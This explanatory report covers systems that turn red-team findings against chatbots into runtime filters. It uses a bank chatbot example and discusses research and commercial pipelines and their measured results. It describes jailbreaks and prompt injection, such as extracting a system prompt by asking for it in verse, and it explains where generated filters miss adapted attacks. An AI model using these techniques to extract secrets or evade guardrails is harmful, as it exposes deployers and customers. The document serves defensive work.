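# Turning Red-Team Findings into Automatically Generated Runtime Guardrails

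## Red teaming, guardrails and the loop between them

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system on purpose, by hand or with software, to find its failures before others do. Security teams have long used it on computer networks. Companies that build products on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, now use it to find inputs that make those products produce harmful or confidential text. Usually, people read through the findings and fixed the failures one at a time. Some developers and security firms now use software that takes the successful attacks, writes a filter against them, tests the filter and deploys it in the running product. This is much faster than repair by hand. It is harder to determine how well a filter made from known attacks works against new ones, and most of the evidence concerns this question.

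### What a red team finds

Suppose a bank runs a chatbot that answers questions about accounts and cards. Its developers have written a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The prompt lists the products the chatbot may discuss and the cases it should pass to a human, and includes an instruction to keep the list private. A tester asks for the system prompt directly, and the chatbot refuses. The tester then asks for it in rhyming verse, and the chatbot replies with four stanzas containing most of it. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls an attack with this aim prompt extraction.

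The red team hands over a record of what the tester typed, how the system responded, why the response counts as a failure, and how often the attack worked (three times in ten, for example). The automated red-teaming system described in *CART* (2026) keeps a similar record for each round, along with a trace of where each attack came from. Many such records make up a probe set, the collection of attacks that developers use to build filters and often to test them. Attacks in the set that share a technique but differ in wording or in what they request form an attack family. Requests written as limericks, sonnets and song lyrics would all belong to the bank's verse family, whether they seek the system prompt or something more sensitive.

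Manual red teaming is slow and costly, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) adds that it is inconsistent and misses some routes of attack. In the automated version that NIST describes, one model writes attacks, a second is the target, and a third, the judge, decides whether each attack succeeded. Each verdict guides the next attempt. Many benchmarks instead submit a fixed list of prompts and score the answers without using the scores to choose new prompts, a procedure that *CART* calls open loop.

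The verse request is a jailbreak, an input written to make a model produce content that its developers want it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page, to redirect what the model does. If the bank's chatbot could read uploaded invoices, a fraudster might plant instructions for the chatbot in one, and the customer who uploaded it would be the victim. (NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, because some writers also use "prompt injection" for instructions that the user types.) Both attacks exploit the fact that a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside material through one channel, where nothing reliably marks which instructions the model should follow.

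### Where the filters sit

A guardrail is a component outside the main model that screens its inputs, outputs or tool calls while it runs. A tool call is the model's request for other software to do something, such as look up a balance. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026), a study set in financial services, describes the common form, in which validators before and after the model check requests and responses against defined policies.

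In the bank's case, the customer's message first goes to an input filter, which blocks it or passes it on. The model then drafts an answer, perhaps consulting documents and calling tools, and sends it to an output filter. Only an answer that passes reaches the customer. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes this layout for customer-facing agents at the ride-hailing company Uber. The conversation has to wait for each filter's decision, so Uber required nine in ten filter calls to finish within 100 milliseconds. That limit rules out many large, thorough models as filters.

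An input filter can stop the verse request before the model processes it, but it has to rely on the request alone to predict what the answer would contain. An output filter can examine the answer itself. It could compare the stanzas with the system prompt, though a defence that looks for shared phrases may miss a loose paraphrase, and NIST notes that nobody has rigorously proved that such defences work. Neither filter covers everything an agent does between the request and the answer. Pal and colleagues state that their filters do not inspect intermediate actions, so if an agent moves money and then writes a confirmation, the output filter examines only the confirmation.

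### From one finding to a released filter, and back

The loop runs in this order: find an attack, confirm it, generalise it, generate a filter, test it, release it, watch it, attack again.

Confirmation comes early because every later step depends on it. Someone must check that the four stanzas contain the real system prompt rather than a plausible invention, and that the attack works more than once. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, do this themselves, then write a description of each new threat and collect at least 30 examples before the automatic stages begin. They keep the human check because an outsider who slipped false examples into the loop could corrupt the filter. The experimental system in *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, 2025) has no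 such check. One language model detects the breach, a second writes the defence, and the defence takes effect at once.

A filter that recognised only the tester's exact words would be nearly useless, so the pipeline next has to generalise from the finding to the family of attacks it belongs to. Sangfor's software extracts the rewriting rules behind a new technique and applies them to plain requests, both harmful and harmless. The harmless ones matter as much as the harmful ones, because without examples of innocent verse the bank's filter may learn to block poetry.

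The pipeline then generates a filter, which may be a rule, a written policy, a stored example or an update to a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories, here "block" and "allow"). Slater's system writes either a text pattern or a stored example used to block inputs that are similar enough in meaning. Uber keeps its classifier fixed and edits the written descriptions that the classifier uses, while Sangfor retrains its classifier.

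Before release, the new filter must pass a release gate, a set of required test results. Sangfor's gate uses the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of blocks that were justified. On a scale of 100, a filter must score at least 95 on the new threat and lose no more than 5 points on any earlier one. After testing, Uber also has a reviewer approve each new policy, which then runs in shadow mode, checking a sample of real traffic without blocking anything. The policy then takes effect for a limited share of traffic, and engineers restore the old one if something goes wrong.

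Monitoring a released filter is difficult. Pal and colleagues warn that neither a rising block rate nor disagreement between the old and new policies measures error, because only examples with known correct answers can do that. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) argues for constant monitoring because red teaming happens in episodes and covers the attackers its planners imagined, so it lags behind attacks that appear only in use. The findings from monitoring return to the start of the process, and the red team attacks the product again with the new filter in place. Firms such as SPLX and Promptfoo sell pipelines of this kind. The documentation for Promptfoo's *Adaptive Guardrails* explains that this last stage is necessary because the filters block patterns similar to those already found, while entirely new types of attack require more red teaming.

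### The slower ways to repair

Sangfor used to do all this by hand. Its defenders discovered an attack, analysts decided how serious it was and who should deal with it, annotators labelled new data, and engineers retrained and redeployed the classifier. Ming and colleagues estimate that this process took 40 to 90 hours per threat and that the team could handle three or four threats a month. The automated loop takes 16 to 24 hours per threat, including about two hours of human work. Over two months in 2026, it closed 14 of 15 new threats. Staff took over the remaining one, an attack in a language with little training data, after the loop had failed on it twice.

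These are the company's own figures. The 16 hours consist of roughly two for confirming the threat, five for generating data, three for checking it and six for training. They exclude the release review and the time before the attack was noticed, which may be the longest part of a customer's exposure. The gain over the manual route is still large, and it comes from automating the repair. Automatic discovery alone would not achieve it because, as Slater points out, a person would still have to analyse each finding, design a remedy and ship it.

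The other alternative is to change the main model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model responds. Adversarial training does this by training a model on attacks made against it so that it handles them correctly. The bank's chatbot would itself learn to decline attacks written in verse, with no extra component and no added delay. But retraining a large model for every finding is expensive, whereas Sangfor's classifier, at 1.7 billion parameters, is small enough to retrain in an afternoon. A fix to the weights also applies only to that model, while a filter can be reused with its successor. Many businesses also rent their model from a supplier and cannot access its weights.

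A filter cannot remove the model's weakness, so any request in verse that gets past it is as likely to work as before. NIST adds that filters built on language models can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the models they protect, so the two layers give less protection than two independent ones would.

### Counting successes and mistakes

Two rates carry most of the argument about filters. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that get past the defence, always relative to a stated set of attacks and number of tries. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a filter wrongly blocks. Slater measured both for Llama Guard 4, a ready-made safety classifier, on 520 attacks and 520 harmless requests:

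| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 479 | 41 | 520 |
| Harmless requests | 224 | 296 | 520 |

The attack success rate is 41 ÷ 520, or 7.9%. The false positive rate is 224 ÷ 520, or 43.1%. This filter would look good if judged only by its attack success rate, but a filter that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of 0%.

Even a filter with a low false positive rate can block more harmless requests than attacks, because harmless requests usually far outnumber attacks. Say the bank's chatbot receives 100,000 requests a day, 100 of them attacks, and a filter blocks 92 of the attacks and 1% of the harmless ones. It blocks 999 harmless requests a day, so more than nine in ten of its blocks are mistakes.

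The attack success rate is the harder of the two to interpret, because many studies count a harmful request as a success if any of several tries gets through. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 1%, the success rate against the same defence rises from 1% with one try to about 60% with 90 tries.

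The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues used three methods to score attacks that translate a request into a rarely used language. The success rate was 96.0% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, 62.7% with a classifier trained on people's preferences between answers, and 2.7% when a judge model checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. On one of the models tested, many of the "successes" only translated the request back into English. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer rest on unequal comparisons of this kind. A fall in the attack success rate from 40% to 5% after a new filter is added is evidence about the filter only if the attacks, the number of tries and the judge stayed the same.

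### What the evidence has to settle

A filter is most likely to stop the attacks used to build it, so testing it on held-out attacks, which developers use only for testing, is more informative. How much the test reveals depends heavily on how much these attacks differ from the ones used to build the filter. If the bank builds its filter from 200 attacks written as limericks and tests it on 50 more, it learns only whether the filter stops limericks. Testing on sonnets would reveal more, and testing on a request in the form of a crossword would reveal more still. For this reason, Pal and colleagues keep near-duplicates and variants from one attack campaign together, in either the building set or the test set.

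Held-out attacks are still fixed in advance, whereas real attackers are adaptive and change their attacks in response to the current defence. Someone attacking the bank would notice that verse had stopped working and try something else. How long a filter stays effective depends on what the attacker can observe and how many tries the bank allows. NIST cautions that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck can achieve.

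An update that fixes one failure can also cause regressions, which are cases that the system handled correctly before the update and handles wrongly after it. For example, the bank's chatbot might write a parent a rhyme about pocket money one week and refuse the same request the next, or a previously blocked attack might work again because the new training data weakened the defense against it. A single update may do little harm, but an automatic pipeline makes many updates, and the harm can add up.

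Finally, people decide how much to rely on this loop. If a dashboard shows every known attack as blocked, the bank may give its chatbot access to payments or cut the red team's budget. If the bank overestimates the filter, customers could end up worse off than with a slower process that it trusted less.

The sources on these questions provide different kinds of evidence. System documentation describes how a pipeline works but seldom how well it performs. Controlled tests measure how filters perform on held-out attacks under fixed conditions, while adaptive experiments let an attacker respond to the defense. Earlier research on adversarial training, patched classifiers and software that generated its own signatures for network attacks examined the same cycle of attack and repair in other settings, and produced some theory about its limits. Records from deployed systems come closest to what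 customers encounter, but companies choose which records to publish, and the records omit attacks that nobody noticed.

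## How a discovered attack becomes a deployed filter

Once the bank's red team confirms that the chatbot reveals its system prompt in verse, a pipeline can turn the finding into at least five kinds of filter. They differ in what the software computes at build time, when it makes the filter from known attacks, and at run time, when the filter screens a live message. These differences largely determine which related attacks a filter stops and which customers it blocks.

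Many pipelines generalise from a single attack by first generating variants of it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) calls this step jailbreak proliferation. A language model summarises the technique in an observed attack, then writes new attacks that use the same technique to request something else. Peng and colleagues generated 1,000 variants per technique. The bank's variants might ask for the list of restricted products as a sonnet, or for the rules on refunds as song lyrics.

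Some variants lose the harmful part of the original attack. One was supposed to request a dangerous device but instead asked how to build a neighbourhood warning signal from household items. If a variant like this stays in the set with the label "attack", the pipeline builds a filter partly designed to block a harmless request.

### Five kinds of filter

The simplest filter is a regular expression, a text pattern that matches messages containing certain words or characters in a certain arrangement. Peng and colleagues had a language model write a pattern for every observed attack and every variant. Software then checked that the pattern ran without errors or long delays, that it matched its own attack, and that it matched nothing in a fixed set of harmless prompts. If a pattern failed, the model received an explanation and tried again, with a limit of five attempts in total. At run time,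 the system blocked any message that matched at least one of the patterns that had passed. Matching a message against the patterns needs no language model, and an engineer can read a pattern to find out why it blocked something.

The bank's pattern might look for "poem", "verse" or "rhyme" within a few words of "instructions". It would catch most direct rewordings of the tester's request but miss a request for a limerick, the misspelling "pome" and the same request in Spanish. It would also block a customer who asks for card activation instructions as a poem.

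A similarity filter compares texts by meaning instead of wording. An embedding model converts each text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings usually get vectors that point in similar directions. At build time the pipeline stores a vector for each known attack. At run time it computes the vector u of the incoming message and compares it with each stored vector v by their cosine similarity, u · v / (|u| |v|), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they have little in common. The filter blocks the message if the highest similarity exceeds a threshold. In a variation on this method, Peng and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on the vectors of attacks and harmless prompts, and gave each harmless prompt five times the weight of an attack to penalize wrong blocks more heavily.

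Once the limerick is stored, the bank's similarity filter would probably catch the sonnet and the song. It could miss the same request inside a long message about mortgages, because a single vector represents the whole message. It might also block a customer's rhymed question about the branch's opening hours for being too similar to the stored attack. Raising the similarity threshold would let that question through, but it would also let through some attacks written as sonnets.

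The third option is a written policy, a rule in ordinary language such as "block requests to restate the assistant's confidential instructions in another form". A language model drafts the rule from the successful attacks. At run time, a language model reads the rule and the incoming message and returns a verdict or a score. Because this rule describes the attacker's aim, it could catch the limerick, the Spanish version and perhaps a request for a crossword. It would miss an attacker who never mentions instructions but goes through the bank's products one at a time, asking whether the chatbot may discuss each. It might also block a customer who asks the chatbot to reword the steps for closing an account more simply, since the model has to judge which instructions are confidential.

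This flexibility makes checks slower. An earlier version of Promptfoo's documentation listed an average of 200 to 500 milliseconds per check, well above Uber's limit.

A pipeline can also show the guard examples of known attacks. It stores the attacks with their vectors, and at run time it adds the ones most similar to the incoming message to the guard's prompt. Peng and colleagues retrieved the five nearest. Similarity only selects the examples, and a language model still makes the decision, so the rhyme about opening hours is more likely to pass than it would be with a similarity threshold alone. But the examples are all attacks, and a guard shown five attacks in verse may block an innocent rhyme just because it is also in verse. The bank's version would probably catch the sonnet. The stored attacks nearest to the crossword would be a poor match, so the guard would have to rely on its original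 training. A new example takes effect as soon as it is stored, so the guard can be repaired quickly.

Fine-tuning, the last of the five, changes the filter itself. Peng and colleagues further trained an existing safety classifier on 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and variants and an equal number of harmless prompts. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. At run time, the classifier scores each message and blocks those above a threshold. After training, the researchers adjusted this threshold until the whole system refused as many requests as before the update.

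The bank's classifier would probably catch most kinds of verse, and other disguises too if the training variants were diverse enough. Its misses are hard to predict because they depend on the features it learned, and nobody can read those from its weights the way they can read a text pattern. It may also block harmless rhymes unless the benign half of its training data includes some, preferably from the bank's own customers.

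### Two commercial pipelines

Promptfoo's pipeline combines text patterns with written policies. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was buying Promptfoo, and the project's code repository now describes it as part of OpenAI. The testing software is still open source, while the adaptive guardrails are part of the enterprise edition.

The software first scans the customer's application by attacking it. Policy generation can take in up to 500 attack examples per vulnerability, but according to Promptfoo, the prompt that asks a language model to write a policy contains only five. When there are more than 20 examples, the software processes them in batches of 25 and then consolidates the resulting policies. The choice of examples matters because if most of the sampled attacks are written as limericks, the policy may well be about limericks. A further step tests a policy against at most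 50 examples.

During consolidation, a language model merges policies that overlap. In an example from the earlier Promptfoo documentation, three separate policies prohibit a well-known role-play jailbreak, requests to play an unrestricted AI, and requests to pretend to be a different assistant. The merged policy covers any attempt to make the assistant adopt another persona to get around its safety guidelines. Merging keeps the list short and may extend protection to personas the scan never tried. It also removes the specific wording, and the current troubleshooting advice for an attack that gets through is to check that the relevant policy "wasn't folded into a broader one".

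At run time, Promptfoo first checks each message against "fast filters", text patterns that the customer sets up for things like card numbers. If one matches, the software acts immediately and skips the language model. Otherwise, a language model checks the message against the policies and gives it a severity between 0 and 1, and the customer's thresholds determine whether to allow, log, warn or block. The check can also return an error, and Promptfoo tells developers to decide in advance how their application will handle one. If the bank's chatbot allows messages through after an error, a guardrail outage leaves it without this protection.

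The earlier version placed up to ten attack examples in the guard's prompt and screened only inputs. The current version screens inputs and outputs by default. To save time, it sends only the policy text at run time, although the same documentation also lists three known violations in the guard's system prompt.

After a scan, someone has to regenerate the guardrail before new findings reach the live filter. They have to force the regeneration, or the software returns the old version from its cache. Regeneration replaces the automatic policies and keeps those that people wrote by hand. So if the bank deletes an automatic policy because it blocks harmless requests about poetry, the next regeneration may bring that policy back along with the fixes the bank wanted.

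Customers have to write rules for tool calls by hand, because the scans do not generate them. If a scan tricks the bank's agent into transferring money, it can produce a policy on the message that caused the transfer, but no automatic check on the transfer itself. The generated policies also do not cover entirely new attack types, for which Promptfoo recommends more red teaming. The earlier documentation called false positives "minimal" but gave no measurements to support this.

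SPLX launched a competing product, Policy Generator, three weeks after Zscaler (2025), a cloud security company, announced its purchase of SPLX on 3 November 2025. According to SPLX's *Introducing Policy Generator* (2025), the product reads the configuration of each test as well as the attacks. The configuration includes the confidential parts of the system prompt, the topics the application may discuss, and any canary words, which are markers that make a leak easy to spot. This could be valuable to the bank because a filter built from the configuration can look for the secret text directly, instead of having to infer what was secret from the four leaked stanzas.

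SPLX claims to have been the first to offer such a pipeline and says it speeds up repair and reduces human error, but the launch post contains no test results for either benefit. The product's documentation, SPLX's *Policy Generator*, describes a more modest output, a template that switches on rules in another company's AI firewall and adjusts their settings. It lists two supported firewalls, from Amazon and Zscaler, although the launch post also mentioned Microsoft's Azure. Under the instructions in SPLX's *Zscaler AI Guard*, users of that firewall can select only tests that already have corresponding firewall rules, so even a serious finding produces no filter if it has no such rule. A person must import the template and complete the configuration before anything takes effect.

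### Designs that update themselves

At both companies, a person starts the update. In two research designs, live traffic triggers the update instead, and each design needs an automatic signal that the current filter has failed.

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses disagreements between an input check and an output check to identify missed attacks. The input check first compares a message with a store of about 2,400 known jailbreaks and scores it on the three most similar. If the message passes, a language model compares it with summaries of attack techniques from 30 research papers. The main model then answers, and the output check compares the answer with about 900 stored answers from earlier jailbreaks. When the output check catches something that the input check missed, the system saves the original message as a candidate for the jailbreak store.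 The input check should then block the next similar message.

To test this loop alone, Chang and colleagues started with an empty store and no outside material. The input check caught 3.3% of attacks at first and 80% after the system had processed about 90 attack prompts. Attacks from fixed templates needed only a few stored examples, because their meaning barely changes when the wording does. The loop worked much less well against TAP and PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting the attack. The later prompts came from the same attack methods as the earlier ones, so the rise to 80% mainly shows how quickly the check improves against methods that already have examples in the store.

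The loop can learn only from attacks that the input check misses and the output check catches. Chang and colleagues also examined attacks that had drawn unsafe answers from one of their target models. With a full store, the input check missed 13.7% of them, and the output check caught only 15.9% of those misses. About five in six of the missed attacks therefore produced no update, although these are the cases where an update is most needed.

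The similarity store also causes mistakes. The system wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless requests, including one for a one-day itinerary in Rome. The closest entry in the store, from a public collection of jailbreaks, was also a request for a travel itinerary. Such entries can get in because the software picks its outside datasets by title, likes and downloads, with no human review. Delay is another obstacle for a bank, because the input check took 6.8 seconds on average and the output check took another 3.6.

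AdaptiveGuard uses unfamiliarity as its signal. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, developed it with Transurban, a toll-road operator whose customer-service assistant runs on a language model. The filter is a small classifier of 137 million parameters, trained on about 19,000 short prompts with the labels "safe" and "unsafe". For each new message x it takes the classifier's internal representation f(x), also a vector, and measures how far it lies from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt in the training data:

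d_c(x) = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

Here μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the training prompts vary in each direction. This quantity, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a message is from the class average relative to how much training prompts usually vary in that direction. If the distances to both classes exceed a threshold, the system treats the message as unfamiliar and updates the classifier on it with LoRA.

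Yang and colleagues tested the detector on 1,050 jailbreaks from ten attack families and 954 ordinary prompts. It flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of its flags were correct. They then trained the classifier on flagged jailbreaks from one family at a time and held out 50 others from that family for testing. The classifier reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, each on a single prompt, though attacks in encoded text or Zulu took longer. Its F1 score on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%. Retraining all the weights instead of using LoRA gave a score of 80%.

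The weak point is that the method treats unfamiliar messages as harmful, when a harmless message can also be unfamiliar, such as a customer's question about her savings account written in verse. Yang and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of the original training prompts would exceed it. At the bank's 100,000 requests a day, even that rate would send about 1,000 ordinary messages a day into retraining. They did not test how those messages would affect the classifier, because they updated it only with real jailbreaks that the detector had correctly flagged. In deployment, a person or some other check would need to label the unfamiliar messages before retraining.

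Yang and colleagues also updated a single classifier on all ten attack families in turn, and it blocked every held-out attack. But they tested each family just after the updates for that family, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier still blocked the first family after learning the tenth.

### Release gates and rollback

A release gate is meant to catch such losses before customers or attackers find them. It tests the filter on held-out attacks from the new family, reruns older attacks to look for regressions, and uses harmless requests to measure wrong blocks. The harmless requests should include some that closely resemble the attack, so the bank needs innocent limericks as well as ordinary questions about overdrafts. The gate should also set a time limit, since a filter that takes seven seconds is of little use in a live chat even if it catches every attack.

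The SecWest talk abstract *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal* outlines a short version of this process for a classifier. Automated agents keep attacking the live model, and both the attacks it missed and the legitimate prompts it wrongly blocked go into retraining. The new model ships only if the share of attacks it catches does not fall and its false positives stay within a limit. Retraining uses both kinds of error because missed attacks alone would push the filter towards blocking more. Sangfor's gate follows the same principle with fixed score limits. Promptfoo's documentation prescribes no limits and tells users to save a policy once they are satisfied with it.

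A gate also has to confirm that its tests ran, and the safe rule is to treat a missing result as a failure. Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*, points out that a test that never ran can be harder to spot than a failed one if the release pipeline still shows a pass. His example is OpenAI's hosted testing service, which the company scheduled to close on 30 November 2026 and recommended replacing with Promptfoo. A pipeline that still called the old service might get no result, and a badly designed gate could count the absence of failures as a pass.

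No test set matches live traffic exactly, so some bad filters will pass. The team can limit the damage by rolling back to an earlier version, if it has kept that version along with its thresholds and the test results that justified it. If the fault is in a single text pattern, policy or stored example, engineers can delete it and leave the rest in place. They can't delete the effect of a bad example from a fine-tuned classifier, because one set of weights holds the effects of every example in the update. Restoring last week's weights removes the mistake but also every fix made since. A system like AdaptiveGuard can change after any message, so it has no earlier version to restore unless its operators save copies on a schedule.

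Rolling back a filter also reopens the hole it closed. If the bank's new policy starts blocking harmless poems, withdrawing it lets the verse attack work again. A middle course is to switch the policy from blocking to logging, which restores service to customers and still lets the bank see who is trying the attack while engineers write a narrower rule.

### How small errors add up

A gate that examines each new rule by itself can still let the whole collection drift into blocking too much. Suppose the bank's pipeline has produced 240 rules. Each wrongly blocks 2 in 10,000 harmless requests, and their mistakes are independent of one another. A harmless request gets through only if all 240 rules pass it, so the share that the bank wrongly blocks is

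1 − (1 − 0.0002)^240 ≈ 4.7%.

Each added rule increases the chance that a harmless request is blocked, by the same formula that describes how each extra try increases an attacker's chance of success.

| Rules in force | Harmless requests wrongly blocked |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% |
| 10 | 0.2% |
| 50 | 1.0% |
| 240 | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 18.1% |

At the bank, 4.7% comes to nearly 4,700 harmless requests a day, compared with about 100 attacks. This figure assumes that the rules misfire independently, but rules from one attack family will often misfire on the same requests. The total would be 0.02% if all 240 rules misfired on exactly the same requests and 4.8% if no two ever misfired on the same one, so the independent case is close to the worst.

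Wrongful blocks are especially likely to accumulate with text patterns, because pipelines can produce patterns in bulk and a single match is enough to block a request. Merging the 240 narrow rules into 12 broader ones would reduce wrongful blocks only if each broad rule wrongly blocked fewer than about 4 in 1,000 harmless requests, which is 20 times the error rate of a narrow rule. A fine-tuned classifier avoids this accumulation because it has one threshold, which engineers can reset after every update to keep the overall rate of wrongful blocks steady, although the reset may let some attacks back in.

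Testing rules one at a time is unlikely to reveal the problem. A rule that wrongly blocks 2 in 10,000 harmless requests has an 82% chance of making no mistakes in a test of 1,000, so most of the 240 would pass even if the gate allowed no errors. Together, the 240 rules would block about 47 of those 1,000 requests. The gate therefore has to test the complete set of filters each time, with a single limit on false positives for the whole set.

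## Controlled tests on attacks the filter has not seen

Experiments on how generated filters handle held-out attacks began with RapidResponseBench, which Peng and colleagues published in November 2024. Defences meant to withstand every jailbreak had kept failing, some within hours of release. Peng and colleagues therefore measured how much protection a developer gains by reacting quickly after seeing one or a few successful attacks of a given kind.

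### RapidResponseBench

The benchmark contains six published jailbreak methods, each treated as one attack family. In all six, the attacker can send prompts and read the answers but cannot see inside the model. Peng and colleagues produced the attacks for building filters by running the methods on 100 of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public list. They ran the same methods on 100 different requests for a first test set, and altered versions of the methods on another 100 for a second. At the bank, if the filter had learned from a sonnet asking for the system prompt, the first test would be a sonnet asking for the refund rules. The second might be a sonnet with misspellings and half its text in Spanish.

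The researchers then protected three language models, GPT-4o and two smaller open ones, with Llama Guard 2 as an input filter. They updated this protection in five ways. Four appeared in the previous section: text patterns, a classifier on vectors, retrieved examples in the guard's prompt, and fine-tuning of the guard. In the fifth, which adds no filter, a language model writes a short reminder for each known attack, and the system appends the reminder for the most similar attack to the incoming message. They used a separate judge model to determine which attacks still worked.

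Fine-tuning did best. After one observed example per family, it cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the same families and more than 15-fold on the altered variants, averaged over the three models. That is a strong result for so few examples, but with a modest change of technique, about sixteen times as much of the original success rate remained.

Text patterns looked almost as promising at first, cutting attack success on the same families more than 15-fold after one example. They lost much more of their effect on the altered variants, as expected of a filter that matches wording. The vector classifier also transferred poorly, while the guard with retrieved examples lost less. A developer who had not tested on the altered variants would have overrated text patterns in particular.

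All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests, though fine-tuning did so the least. Peng and colleagues measured this on WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations whose compilers had filtered out inappropriate content. They point out that the fine-tuned guard had also been trained on harmless requests from WildChat, so part of its good score may come from learning what WildChat looks like. The test requests were also easy, because nobody had chosen them to resemble the attacks.

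Most of the fine-tuned guard's success came from training on generated variants of attacks. Peng and colleagues varied the number of variants per family from zero to 1,000, repeating examples where necessary to keep the amount of training constant. Across both test sets, the attack success rate against the guard fell from about 12% without variants to about 1.3% with 1,000 per family. Text patterns and the vector classifier gained less, with attack success rates falling by roughly half. The quality of the model writing the variants mattered less than their number. Replacing the weakest model with the strongest, which was about fifty times as large, cut the attack success rate against the fine-tuned guard by around 40%, though the rate did not fall with every stronger model. The change barely helped the other methods.

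The main weakness of the experiment is that Peng and colleagues chose the altered variants in advance. They meant the variants to represent changes an attacker might make, but designed none of them to beat the finished filter. That could matter a lot, since one of their own attacks had no success against Llama Guard 2 until they adapted it to that guard. They also warn that attackers who know how the response works may find ways to exploit it.

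The experiment also tested the filter only on attack families of which it had already seen at least one example. In this design, the developer always notices the first attack, but by then the attack has already had its effect. Peng and colleagues conclude that rapid response suits cases where a single failure does little harm. The bank could tolerate one leaked system prompt more easily than one fraudulent transfer.

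### Larger steps away from the known attacks

Later researchers have mostly extended this design instead of repeating it. Before building AdaptiveGuard, Yang and colleagues tested an unmodified Llama Guard on 100 plain harmful requests and on the same requests in three different disguises. It blocked 72% of the plain requests, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the disguised ones. Because the underlying requests were the same, the disguises account for the whole drop. These figures show roughly how well a guard may perform before it has seen any example of an attack family, a case RapidResponseBench leaves out.

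A filter builder can also imitate that case by leaving whole kinds of attack out of training. Dingeto and Leeney (2026), in *AgentRedBench*, did this for prompt injection against agents that use business software such as email, calendars and customer records. Their filter is a small classifier that reads whatever these services return before the agent does. They trained it on 660 generated attacks and 3,070 harmless texts, and tested it with different things missing from the training data:

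| Missing from the training data | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| Four of the 24 connected services | 99.2% |
| One of three attack types (each in turn) | 82–89% |
| Attacks written by two other companies' models | 85.5% and 90.0% |
| Attacks that enter through one service and act through another | 88.2% |

Moving a familiar attack to a new service barely reduced the filter's performance, but a new type of attack or a new writer reduced it by 9 to 18 percentage points. RapidResponseBench shows a similar pattern, although the drop here was smaller than for the ready-made guard that Yang and colleagues tested. This difference may arise partly because a single pipeline produced all the attacks. Dingeto and Leeney, of the software company StackOne, explain that such a small classifier can recognise the attacks because they share surface features. Some of these features may come from the pipeline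 and be absent from attacks that people write.

With the filter in place, attacks on three target models succeeded about 11% of the time, compared with 86–88% without it. The researchers replayed identical attacks in both conditions, so differences between the attacks can't explain the drop. However, replaying them also gave the attacker no chance to respond to the filter.

Simple keyword rules can do far worse. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (Maiorano, 2026) describes software that turns each successful test attack into an alert rule for a security monitoring system, chosen from a library of 23 templates. In one check, the first rules fired on every message, but Maiorano warns that this result is circular because the software built each message from the rule's own first keyword. The same kind of rule fired on none of 50 requests from AdvBench, because its keywords came from the typical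 wording of jailbreaks, while AdvBench requests ask for harmful things directly.

Maiorano then rewrote the templates to look for harmful topics as well, and they caught 30 of the 50 requests. In a real monitoring system they caught only 15, because converting them to that system's format changed some of the patterns. The rise from zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the failure on these 50 requests had prompted the rewrite, so they were no longer held out. A second list of 50 requests, from a collection called HarmBench, is a fairer test. The rules caught seven of these, although the list also covers subjects that the templates were never meant to address. The rules also flagged two of 26 harmless requests.

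### The Self-Improving Safety Framework

The 0.27% attack success rate that Slater reports for the Self-Improving Safety Framework (2025, revised in 2026) seems remarkable compared with these results. Explaining it requires following a request through the system.

The framework first checks the request against its learned rules, though each trial starts with none. If no rule matches, the target model writes an answer. The main target was a version of Mistral 7B without safety training, so that any protection would come from the framework. A judge model, GPT-4o, then reads the request and the answer before the user sees anything, and withholds the answer if it is harmful. Whenever the judge withholds an answer, GPT-4 Turbo writes a new rule from that case.

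Slater sent all 520 AdvBench requests through this loop in each of five trials. On average, the system wrote 240 rules per trial, and a rule first blocked a request at about the eighth prompt. Across the 2,600 requests, about seven harmful answers reached the user. But the rules blocked only 278 of the 520 requests in an average trial, and nearly all the rest depended on the judge. Slater says the judge is the main reason for the attacks' low success rate, which would still be low without any learned rules. He says the rules make the system faster and cheaper, because checking them takes 11 to 15 milliseconds, while the judge takes about a second and requires a call to an outside company.

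A second experiment measured the effect of the rules separately. The system wrote 159 rules from the first 260 requests. Slater then froze the rules and sent the other 260 requests. The rules blocked 178 of these, or 68.5%. The judge caught 81 of the remaining 82, and one harmful answer got through. The attack success rate for the whole system was 0.38% in both halves, and the paper lists this zero gap among its main results. However, a good judge would produce equal rates in both halves even if no rule ever matched, so the 68.5% is the relevant measure of the generated rules.

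Only 45 of the 159 rules fired on any of the new requests. The other 114 added no protection in this test, though each could still block a harmless message. These unused rules may have been too narrow, or may have covered subjects that did not come up again in the second half.

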